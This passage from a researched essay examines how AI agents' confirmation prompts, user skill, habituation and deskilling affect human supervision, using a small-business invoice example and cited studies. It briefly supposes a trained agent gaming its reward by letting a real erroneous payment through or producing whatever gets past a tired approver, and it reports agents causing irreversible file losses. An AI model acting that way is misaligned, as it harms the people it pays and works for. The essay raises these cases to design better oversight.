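Students who had seen the aid fail at the start gradually came to trust it again, but they kept checking. Over the two hours they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure, and the gap did not close. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a bad experience affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. But nearly all the reduction in errors came in the half-hour sessions. After two hours the difference in errors was three students against two,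 which is no evidence of a lasting benefit.

The two studies' results may differ because the learners had to check in different ways. The students had practised finding each fault by hand, so they knew which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis, and could check them in a few clicks. The programmers had to invent a new test for every program. Seeing a failure could make them want to check without showing them how. If this explanation is right, a lesson will last longer when it teaches the manager a routine, such as opening the delivery notes whenever a supplier bills twice in a month, than when it gives her only a general feeling that the agent makes mistakes.

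Such a routine would cover duplicates and probably little else. The spacecraft experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure doesn't prepare people for another, even when both come from the same machine. The manager would need separate routines for forged bank details and for an agent that pays a disputed bill to clear the backlog. She can apply her general knowledge of invoices to errors nobody has taught her about, but she had that knowledge before the agent arrived.

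The joinery firm pays about a dozen invoices a week. If a practice error kept the manager alert through the next 20 correct invoices, one every ten days or so would be enough. If it kept her alert for only one, she would need practice almost constantly, and an automated check would be a better use of the money. Even the figure of 20 comes from diagnoses made in a single afternoon, when the students had little time to forget. With the invoices spread over ten days and other work in between, the manager might forget the lesson after far fewer of them. Bahner, Reichenbach, Mozannar and the coding researchers all tested people in the same session as the lesson, so to still be checking delivery notes in week ten, a manager would have to remember the lesson for far longer than any of their participants did.

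## Whether confirmations should fade as the user's skill grows

The teaching agent in the joinery office asks the manager for confirmation less often as her judgement improves. But if she is likely to forget her lessons before week ten, a confirmation for every invoice would at least remind her of them. The idea that support should shrink as skill grows comes from research on teaching, and it fits some parts of a confirmation better than others.

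### What a teacher takes away

In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), Wood, Bruner and Ross studied a tutor who helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor did what the child couldn't yet do, and did less as the child managed more. Belland (2017), in *Instructional Scaffolding in STEM Education*, credits them with the idea of fading and notes that it originally depended on a teacher who judged the learner's performance and adjusted the help. Much educational software instead withdraws help on a fixed schedule, or when the learner presses a button to say she no longer needs it. Belland adds that learners often struggle to make this decision well, which is a reason to be cautious about letting users turn off an agent's confirmations with a "don't ask again" box.

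Slava Kalyuga and colleagues later gave another reason for fading, which they called the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps novices can be useless to more experienced learners, or hold them back, because they have to reconcile it with what they already know. Beginners in algebra, for example, tend to learn more from studying solved problems, while advanced students tend to learn more from solving problems themselves. By week ten, a manager who opens the delivery notes out of habit still has to read a paragraph telling her to open them and gains nothing from it.

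The evidence that fading itself improves learning is weak. Belland and his co-workers combined 144 experiments on software that supports students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found that the support improved learning by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Support that faded had an average effect of 0.62 across only 12 of the 333 results, while support that never changed had an average effect of 0.46 across 216, and the difference could be chance. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), the journal article on the same analysis, reports that the rule for changing the support made no difference either.

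Smaller analyses by the same group had found evidence against fixed schedules. Belland, Walker and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, found that support adapted to the learner's performance worked better than support that faded on a timetable. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found that fading on a timetable did worse than no fading at all. The larger analysis confirmed neither result, but none of this research supports removing prompts after ten weeks regardless of what the user has learned.

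Belland also notes that the analysis did not focus on whether students could apply their learning to new situations. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a study of AI help for language learners, distinguishes fading from maintenance, which is what learners can keep doing once support is unavailable. For a supervisor, maintenance matters more than how well she performs while the hints are still on the screen.

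Removing a confirmation also has different consequences from removing a hint. A student who no longer gets hints may get a sum wrong, but she can try another. If the agent stops asking, it pays the bill before the manager can catch a mistake. A good confirmation request both teaches the manager and holds the payment, but the agent can drop the teaching and keep the pause. It might stop explaining delivery notes in week four and still ask about every timber bill in week forty. Research on classroom support is relevant to the explanations, but it can't settle whether the agent should pay without asking.

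### Why people stop reading

Confirmation prompts can keep appearing long after users have stopped paying attention to them. Salerno and colleagues cite older research on security warnings, which found that people become habituated to warnings and that the way a warning is presented affects how they respond. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), for example, Akhawe and Felt found that people in everyday use clicked through about a third of Firefox's security certificate warnings but 70% of Chrome's. The two browsers also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a warning's design can slow the loss of attention.

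Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno's questions about agents' permission requests, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. The researchers suspect more people had become less careful than said so, because the figures are self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing.

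However, about three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, people can still notice a rare, risky request among routine ones, though presumably less reliably as the routine ones multiply.

Becoming less careful can also be sensible. A manager who has checked the electricity bill nine times and found it correct has good reason to check the tenth less closely. But her tenth approval looks the same in the log whether she has learned that the bills are reliable, got bored or was in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If an agent stopped prompting people who approve everything, those who read least would lose their prompts first, while a careful manager who refused one payment in ten would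 keep getting them.

### What a prompt is worth

An invented example helps show when to remove prompts. Suppose one in 100 of the agent's actions is harmful, and each harmful action costs the firm £500. Without supervision, the expected loss is £5 per action. Each prompt costs the manager £1 of attention. Alternatively, she can let the actions run and watch a list of them as it grows, which costs her 20p per action. Per action, either method is worth £5 times the share of harm it stops, minus its cost.

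As a novice, she catches 28% of harmful actions at prompts. This is between the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused and the 60% of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when each action needed their approval. By watching, she catches 5%, because she doesn't yet know what to look for in a moving list. Once skilled, she catches 75% at prompts and 60% by watching.

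| Situation | Value of a prompt, per action | Value of watching, per action |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, harm costs £500 | £0.40 | £0.05 |
| Skilled, harm costs £500 | £2.75 | £2.80 |
| Skilled, harm costs £5,000 | £36.50 | £29.80 |
| Skilled, harm costs £500, prompts have become routine and she catches 60% | £2.00 | £2.80 |
| Skilled, harm costs £500, half of what she sees by watching is too late to stop | £2.75 | £1.30 |

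Skill makes each prompt almost seven times as valuable here, because the user makes better use of it, even though a skilled user might seem to need fewer prompts. Watching comes out 5p ahead of prompts only because her skill at watching has improved even more. With a harm of £5,000, the extra 15% that she catches at prompts is worth far more than the 80p of attention she would save without them.

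On these figures, prompts are the best method for a novice once a harmful action costs more than about £360, and for a skilled user once it costs more than about £530. Her training would therefore justify removing prompts only for actions that cost between those two amounts. The duplicate timber bill, at £1,840, would still need a prompt. Different numbers would move both limits, and if she became as good at watching as she is at reading prompts, watching would always be the better method. But an agent can't infer from her skill alone that it should stop asking.

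Skill justifies fading the confirmations here because it lets her supervise with less effort, by watching the agent work or perhaps by reading Friday's whole payment plan at once. But she may be good at answering prompts without being good at the method that would replace them, so the agent would need evidence of both skills before it dropped the prompts.

Habituation is another reason to reduce confirmations. If constant prompts lower her catch rate from 75% to 60%, she does no better at prompts than by watching, and prompts cost five times as much. Habituation can also weaken her checks on actions that matter more. For a harm of £5,000, prompts are better than watching only if she catches more than about 62% of harmful actions at them. The manager who has clicked through 40 requests about stationery may treat the request about new bank details the same way, and this is a better reason to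 remove the stationery requests than saving time.

Prompts also lose their teaching value. Suppose that 200 prompts turn the novice into a skilled supervisor. Each later action then yields £2.80 of protection instead of 40p, so over the next 1,000 actions her practice is worth £2,400, or £12 per prompt. That could justify asking her about a £12 box of screws in the first week. Once she has learned what she can from such prompts, more of them would only interrupt her. This calculation assumes that prompts teach, but Jones and colleagues found that people learned nothing about which assistant to trust unless they saw the right answers. A prompt with two buttons and no feedback may therefore teach her nothing.

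A more reliable agent would also justify fewer prompts, whatever the user's skill. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, a prompt for the skilled manager would cost 62p more than it saved, while watching would still be worth 10p. But if the agent asks less because it has improved, not because she has, she may be no better prepared for the mistakes that remain.

### Actions that nobody can take back

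Watching and review help only if the user can still act on what she sees. The last row of the table shows that if half of the errors she spots have already done their damage, watching is worse than prompts even when the harm costs only £500.

Agents' errors with files can be hard to undo. Among the incidents and attacks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% caused partly or wholly permanent losses. In one in ten of the reports that covered the user's awareness, the user found out only later. Public reports like these probably overrepresent disasters, but they include the loss of personal documents that had no other copy.

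Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether and how the user can undo the action, and that actions that are hard to undo get a stronger warning or a further confirmation. At the joinery firm, the agent would therefore keep asking about new bank details and large payments for as long as the manager uses it, as it does in the week-ten story. These prompts would also be infrequent, so she would have less opportunity to get used to them.

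A designer can sometimes make the action reversible instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to reject. The joinery firm could hold each day's payments until five o'clock so that the manager could cancel one from the list. That would make watching far more useful and allow more prompts to fade, but it wouldn't help once the agent had emailed a password to a stranger.

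### What existing designs respond to

Several researchers have built or proposed systems that ask for confirmation less often over time. These systems differ in whether the agent's freedom to act without asking depends on its own record, the user's preferences or the user's skill.

Hedwig, a coding agent, responds mainly to the user's preferences. Shukla, Feng and Wang (*Hedwig*, 2026) designed it after surveying 21 engineers, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. Before an action, Hedwig applies any hard rules, such as never writing to a protected folder. It then describes the action with 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, the model's confidence, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. A statistical model turns these features into a score. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig goes ahead silently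 if the score is above 0.90. If the score is between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but lists the action for the user to inspect later. Below 0.20, it stops and asks.

The statistical model adjusts its weights after every decision. Three refusals about one file make Hedwig stricter about it, while five approvals about another make it more lenient. If the user approves at least 90% of actions, Hedwig treats this as a preference for fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users as a group accepted 93% of prompts, which would have met that threshold. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but it doesn't measure whether she catches errors. In the joinery office, approving both timber bills would count twice in favour of paying the merchant without asking.

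Hedwig can also become stricter. A user can revoke its permission to act alone on one topic without erasing the rest of what it has learned, and it keeps asking about some structural changes to programs even when the user approves nearly everything. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 11 file changes, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. It asked the cautious developer for confirmation six times and the permissive one four times. It asked about all four changes that an AI judge thought the cautious developer would want to see, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about two. No real users took part, and Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether an action is reversible.

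In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a proposal from the company Pheo, the agent's record matters most. The agent has a separate level of freedom for each skill. At first it only observes. After a human authorises it, it produces drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, it prepares real actions that the supervisor must approve. At the highest level, it acts alone and the supervisor handles exceptions.

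An agent can move up from the drafting levels only if humans had to correct a small share of its outputs and that share is lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system can score quality reliably, enough outputs must also pass that check. A human must then authorise the promotion. Suppose the manager corrects 6 of the agent's first 50 invoices, but only 1 of 50 three batches later. The correction rate has fallen from 12% to 2%, so she could let the agent pay invoices on its own. At a dozen invoices a week, this takes about four months. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that made no mistakes from the start, because its correction rate could not fall.

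The manager's corrections would also fall from six to one if she stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend regular checks with deliberately planted errors, which would make the decision depend partly on her skill. Even when she reads everything, 50 invoices are a small sample. An agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong has about a 60% chance of processing 50 without a mistake. Weber and Taneja tested how well their software maintained the quality of an AI model's answers, as scored by another AI model, but they did not test whether the promotion rule gave agents freedom at the right time.

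In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat confirmations as a scheduling problem, and they too base the schedule on the agent's accuracy. They watched eight people use agents. The participants usually confirmed the final result and, if something looked off, searched the history for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Frequent confirmations take time, but when they are rare, the user has to search through more steps to find an error and the agent has more work to redo. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is 90%, so the agent can safely complete more steps before asking for confirmation.

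The scheduler estimates how long each possible gap between confirmations would take, including the time likely to be lost to errors, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest plan. In one five-step example, it asks the user to confirm after the second and third steps, then runs the last two without a confirmation between them. Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, the schedules cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The schedules saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but made the task slightly longer when it came late.

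The only thing the scheduler's calculation includes about the user is how long she takes to check. The calculation is based on the assumption that she recognises any error whenever she checks, although the first eight people failed to identify one in 5 of their 40 trials. Confirmations would probably increase, not fade, as a user got faster, because each would take less time while the agent would still need just as long to redo its work. This agrees with the joinery example, in which skill made prompts more valuable.

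Zhou's participants often wanted fewer confirmations for tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping basket, but agents frequently failed at that task. Following their preferences would have removed checks where they were most useful. But the scheduler minimises only time, so it treats a wrong basket and an irreversible payment alike, apart from how long each takes to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions consider factors other than time and require confirmation for high-stakes actions.

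None of these systems requires the user to demonstrate skill before it asks her for fewer confirmations, although Weber and Taneja's seeded checks come close. An agent with that requirement would have to show her known errors and see which ones she caught. It would also have to consider its own track record and her preferences, since a skilled supervisor may still have an unreliable agent or want to approve every payment to a relative.

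### When prompts should come back

Permissions are easier to widen than to narrow. Wang and colleagues observed that "always allow" and session-wide approvals steadily expand what an agent may do, and they found no product with a principled way to both loosen and tighten its limits. Confirmation prompts should be able to return when a user struggles, as a teacher's support can, preferably before the struggle does any harm.

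The clearest occasion for a confirmation is an action outside the limits the user has approved. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, software that stands between an agent and its tools. If the user allows searches of one folder only, later searches there need no prompt, but ConLeash asks again if the agent tries to search the whole home directory. To detect when an action crosses a limit, it compares where the data comes from, where it would go, how sensitive it is and what the action would do. In recordings of 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a limit.

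With such a system, the joinery manager could approve payments of up to £500 to the timber merchant's existing account. The prompt would return for a forged invoice with new bank details and for the £1,840 bill. Two copies of a £300 bill would both go through because they would stay within the limits. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried ConLeash preferred it to ordinary permission prompts, but a preference for well-designed limits doesn't show that people set them correctly.

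Prompts should also return when the agent takes on a new kind of task, even if it already has permission for it. As the spacecraft experiments suggest, the manager's success with duplicate invoices is little evidence that she can judge a foreign tax form. Weber and Taneja's design automatically reduces the agent's freedom when it receives unfamiliar input or when corrections rise above a limit, and restoring that freedom requires new evidence and a new authorisation.

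A model update is harder to detect from the work. The invoices look the same as before, but the new model may recognise duplicates differently. If the system waits for corrections to rise, some bad payments may go out first. It would be safer to ask for confirmation more often for a while after an update, starting with the kinds of payment where the developer knows the agent's behaviour has changed.

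Prompts that faded because of one person's skill should return when someone else takes over. If the manager's nephew handles the invoices in August using her account and settings, the agent won't ask him about small payments, even though he doesn't have her judgement. The manager's own judgement may also have slipped after six months' leave. Neither of them can be relied on to ask for more prompts, since people in *Looks Fine to Me* were often unaware of their own lapses. It would be better to restore the prompts when the user misses an error in the practice queue.

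The returning prompts should cover only the affected work, because bringing them all back would restart the habituation that fading was meant to avoid. They should also include practice errors. If the joinery firm pays 24 invoices in the fortnight after an update, and the new model gets one in 100 wrong, there is a 79% chance that none of them contains a mistake. The manager could then approve every invoice correctly without showing that she would recognise a bad one.

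## Whether working with agents erodes the skill that supervision needs

A practice queue can show that the office manager no longer recognises a bad invoice, but it can't restore the knowledge she has lost. She gained that knowledge over years of matching bills to delivery notes, which the agent now does. She needs it to supervise the agent, just as people in the silent-defect experiment needed programming skill to catch an agent's errors.

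The manager could lose a skill she already has. If her nephew takes over the office in five years, he might never acquire it, because the agent will already be paying the invoices when he arrives. Researchers in medical education call this never-skilling. The manager needs enough practice to keep the skill, while her nephew has to learn the work from the beginning. There is also much better evidence about people in his position than in hers.

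### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine. In procedures done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commentary in the journal that published the study described this as the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling by AI.

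Margondai and colleagues also set out the published criticisms. The study was observational and covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates. It didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at searching. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI didn't improve detection. That makes dependence on it less likely, although a doctor who trusted an ineffective assistant might still look less carefully.

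Even if the drop is real, it shows how well doctors work without the AI. A supervisor has to find what the AI misses while it is on, and the detection rate without AI is only indirect evidence of how well doctors can do this.

Aviation has a longer record with automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), whose work Margondai and colleagues treat as the best-established model, found that pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact, although Bainbridge had worried that operators would lose those too. Pilots' thinking skills suffered more, including keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. By analogy, the joinery manager could probably still enter a payment after a year of leaving it to the agent. But she might be slower at most of what supervision requires, which is noticing problems, such as the timber merchant billing twice, and working out why they happened.

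### Skills that never form

Randomised experiments have tested what happens when people use AI for work they are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a software library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half of them had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

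The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, the skill closest to supervision. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

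*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger but shorter experiments with 1,222 people, in sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared before the last three problems. The table shows how participants did on those problems.

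| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment instead tested participants before they had the AI, and the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

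People who never had AI had just practised on the earlier problems by themselves, so the others may have done worse simply because they missed that practice. Liu and colleagues argue that AI also made people less willing to try, because it had accustomed them to instant answers. If so, this matters for supervision, because a manager with a puzzling bill has to be willing to ring the merchant. But participants' pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect might last only minutes.

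*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found weaker evidence of harm. In the experiment, 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then spent 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could buy hints from a simulated AI, and then worked alone again. Between the first and last phases, people without access to hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32.

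The difference between cheap hints and none is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and all three groups were about equally accurate at the end. The cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without hints. About 40% of the people who could buy hints never did, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with hints overstated how well they would do alone.

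Those experiments used assistants that answer questions or give hints. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students they would have to answer questions about their code afterwards.

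The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not do much better. Both groups had help from AI, so the experiment shows what people lose by not writing code themselves, rather than the effect of AI in general.

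With the agent, weaker programmers also produced code as accurate as stronger programmers did, but they understood it less. An employer could therefore no longer tell from the finished code who was fit to supervise the agent.

All four teams measured learning in a single sitting of about two hours at most. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the resulting gap. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not at the scale of real use, and usage data cover that scale but don't show whether people learn. The paper does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning at scale. To find out about the nephew, someone would have to follow trainees like him for a year or more.

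### How people used the AI

Some people who used AI in these experiments learned nearly as much as those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted 24 of those programmers by how they used it.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
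| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI, and they were among the fastest. But these groups are tiny, and Anthropic warns that the comparison doesn't show that how people used the AI caused their scores. For example, curious programmers may ask more questions and also remember more of the answers.

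Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second fraction experiment. Of the people with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation here, though people chose how to use the AI. In the puzzle experiment, people who spent more of their time working before they asked for a hint improved more, while the number of hints made no apparent difference.

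Careful review seems to help less than doing the work. Students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically by typing the next request. The careful reviewers already knew more web programming, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

Asking the agent for explanations didn't help these students either. The six who asked it to explain the project averaged 64%, compared with 65% for those who pasted in the task description, though many students did both. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked for explanations did better, perhaps because most of them then wrote the code themselves.

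*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) offers a general reason for this, arguing that people acquire an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished products is no substitute. On this view, the nephew could approve payments for years without learning to match an invoice. The view may be too strict, since the two programmers who questioned the AI's finished code scored 86%, but two people are weak evidence.

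### Professionals who could not explain their own work

One might expect experienced professionals to keep better track of what an agent does for them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company, who thought aloud while using a coding agent for 30 minutes. Their task, taken from a real hiring test, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving.

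When left to itself, the agent built the stand-in from the same measurements it then used to predict it, so the model's apparent accuracy of at least 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a model, 11 had this error, and none of them noticed it. Four of those 11 were experts in data science by the study's measure.

People who left more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less of it. The seven participants who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of it, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. Two designers handed in complete work but could not explain how their models worked. Ma and colleagues also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is thin. Validity scores averaged 62% for those who understood more and 51% for the rest, a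 difference that could be due to chance. The researchers present all their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

Expertise helped only the people who used it. Experts averaged 51% on understanding and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the results. Novices couldn't make up for their lack of expertise by asking questions for half an hour. One designer spent the session asking about concepts, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

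A tour of the agent's settings would not have revealed the error to any of the 11. A warning that agents often make this mistake might have helped, which is a reason to teach users how the agent fails. But a designer who doesn't know how such a model works would struggle to find the mistake even with the warning.

### Leaving some invoices to the manager

If supervision depends on knowing the work, an agent that teaches its users to supervise will sometimes have to leave the work to them. People buy agents to save themselves work, so this needs a good justification.

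Suppose the joinery firm's agent leaves one of the week's dozen invoices for the manager to process from start to finish, which takes her 15 minutes. At £20 an hour, this costs £260 a year. Suppose also that the practice keeps her chance of catching a duplicate at 60% instead of letting it slip to 45%. If one £1,840 duplicate turns up a year, the practice is worth £276, and the firm roughly breaks even. If an automated check already stops nine duplicates in ten, the practice is worth about £28. On these invented figures, duplicates alone don't justify the practice, though it might also help her handle disputed bills and weeks when the agent is out of service.

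The aviation research suggests a cheaper form of practice. The manager doesn't need to practise typing account numbers, so the agent could fetch the invoice, order and delivery note, and give its own view only after she has decided whether to pay. If this takes three minutes a week, it costs £52 a year.

However, deciding which documents to look at is part of the skill. Ma and colleagues also asked their participants to review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half spotted most of the errors visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the evidence. A manager who always receives the right three documents may forget to look for them. The agent could provide them most weeks and leave her to find them herself once a month.

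The case for unaided work is stronger for her nephew, because randomised trials support the worry that skills never form, while the worry that existing skills fade rests mainly on one disputed medical study and evidence from aviation. Processing his first 50 invoices himself, at 15 minutes each, would take about a month and cost a one-off £250. He could ask the agent what a credit note is, but it would not tell him whether to pay a bill until he had decided for himself. Nobody has tested whether 50 invoices would be enough.

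It may be hard to get people to practise without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. A busy manager who is given a practice invoice could paste it into another company's chatbot. Many people would also rather not practise. The students in Balepur's experiment recognised that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it.

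Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic incentive for companies that sell agents to encourage people to rely on AI less. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. They want AI systems to give feedback that exercises users' memory and critical thinking, and they think this will require public information campaigns and regulation.

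### Skills that can be let go

One of Balepur's students asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the website. There may be no point for someone who only wants a working game, and Balepur and colleagues accept that a quick result can be enough for a personal project.

People have also handed work to machines before without becoming less capable. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because it can also compose the solution, which a calculator leaves to the person. But they regard this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

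In programming, some skills matter less than others for supervision. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can easily correct a syntax error by searching the web or asking an AI. They expect syntax to matter less as AI writes more of the code, but they expect people will still need to read code, debug it and understand the concepts behind it.

The joinery office manager can safely forget the accounting software's keyboard shortcuts. She can also stop adding up columns, because if the software gets a total wrong, the books won't balance and someone will look into it. But if she stops asking whether the timber came, probably nobody will notice the second payment.

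## How an agent could be trained to teach supervision

A developer who wants the manager to keep asking whether the timber was delivered would have to specify when the agent should raise the question with her and when it should just pay the bill. The agent could explain something, ask her to judge first, say nothing, or hand the work back.

The agent should explain a fact the user doesn't know if she will need it again and can't easily discover it, such as that the agent recognises duplicates only by invoice number. It should explain this once, with a check she can try on the bank's website, and repeat it only if she later misses that kind of error. It should ask for her judgment, and wait for her answer before giving its own view, if she knows enough to decide, she can find out afterwards whether she was right, and either she is due some practice or a mistake would be serious.

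The agent should skip the lesson when she has already shown that she can check this kind of invoice and a pause would teach her nothing new. It should still report its doubts, and still ask for confirmation wherever the rules for fading require it. It should hand back a whole invoice, including the search for the documents, when her practice results are slipping or when her nephew has yet to learn the work.

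### What the training would reward

A developer could express all this as a single score for the agent to maximise:

*J = V + wS − cT*

V is the value of the work done, minus the harm from any mistakes. S is the user's ability to catch errors some weeks later without the agent's help. T is the time the agent takes up, and c sets the penalty for that time. The weight w sets how much a better supervisor is worth compared with work done today. If w is zero, the agent gains nothing by teaching.

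If there is one £1,840 duplicate a year, each percentage point on the joinery manager's chance of catching it is worth £18.40 a year. A three-minute weekly question costs £52 a year, so it pays for itself if it keeps her chance about three points higher than it would be without the question. If an automated check already stops nine duplicates in ten, the question would have to keep her chance 28 points higher. The right weight therefore differs between users, and someone has to choose it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) argues that users should set such goals themselves and that managers should not impose them.

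A large enough weight on S could also reward the agent for letting a real duplicate through, because people learn from failures. The sum alone might not prevent this, so the developer would need a fixed rule that practice errors never leave the practice queue.

### Late rewards and poor substitutes

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. A coding agent can get its score within minutes, when the tests pass or fail, but a teaching agent would have to wait until week ten for S. By then the manager will have had several lessons, a holiday and perhaps a real duplicate, and it is hard to tell which of them affected S.

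Suppose a course of ten lessons raises users' chance of catching a planted error from 30% to 60%, and each lesson contributes three percentage points. If every user faces one planted error, a developer needs about 42 users with the course and 42 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the course's effect. Detecting one lesson's effect would take about 4,000 users in each group.

Approvals and satisfaction ratings arrive much sooner, but they measure something else. Training on approvals could reward whatever gets past a tired user, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Ratings can also mislead. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking felt they had learned more from AI help chosen to make their immediate answers accurate than from help chosen to make them learn. Tests found no significant difference in what they had learned,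 but a developer who trained on their ratings would have dropped the help chosen to make them learn.

Simulated users would remove the wait, but the agent would learn whatever the simulation got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues avoided simulated users because researchers still understand too little about how people make decisions with AI. They cite the assumption that explanations would help people judge when to rely on AI, though explanations generally don't. A simulated manager built on that assumption would improve with every explanation, so the agent would learn to explain everything. If the simulated manager never got tired, the agent might learn to ask her questions constantly.

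### Instructions and product modes

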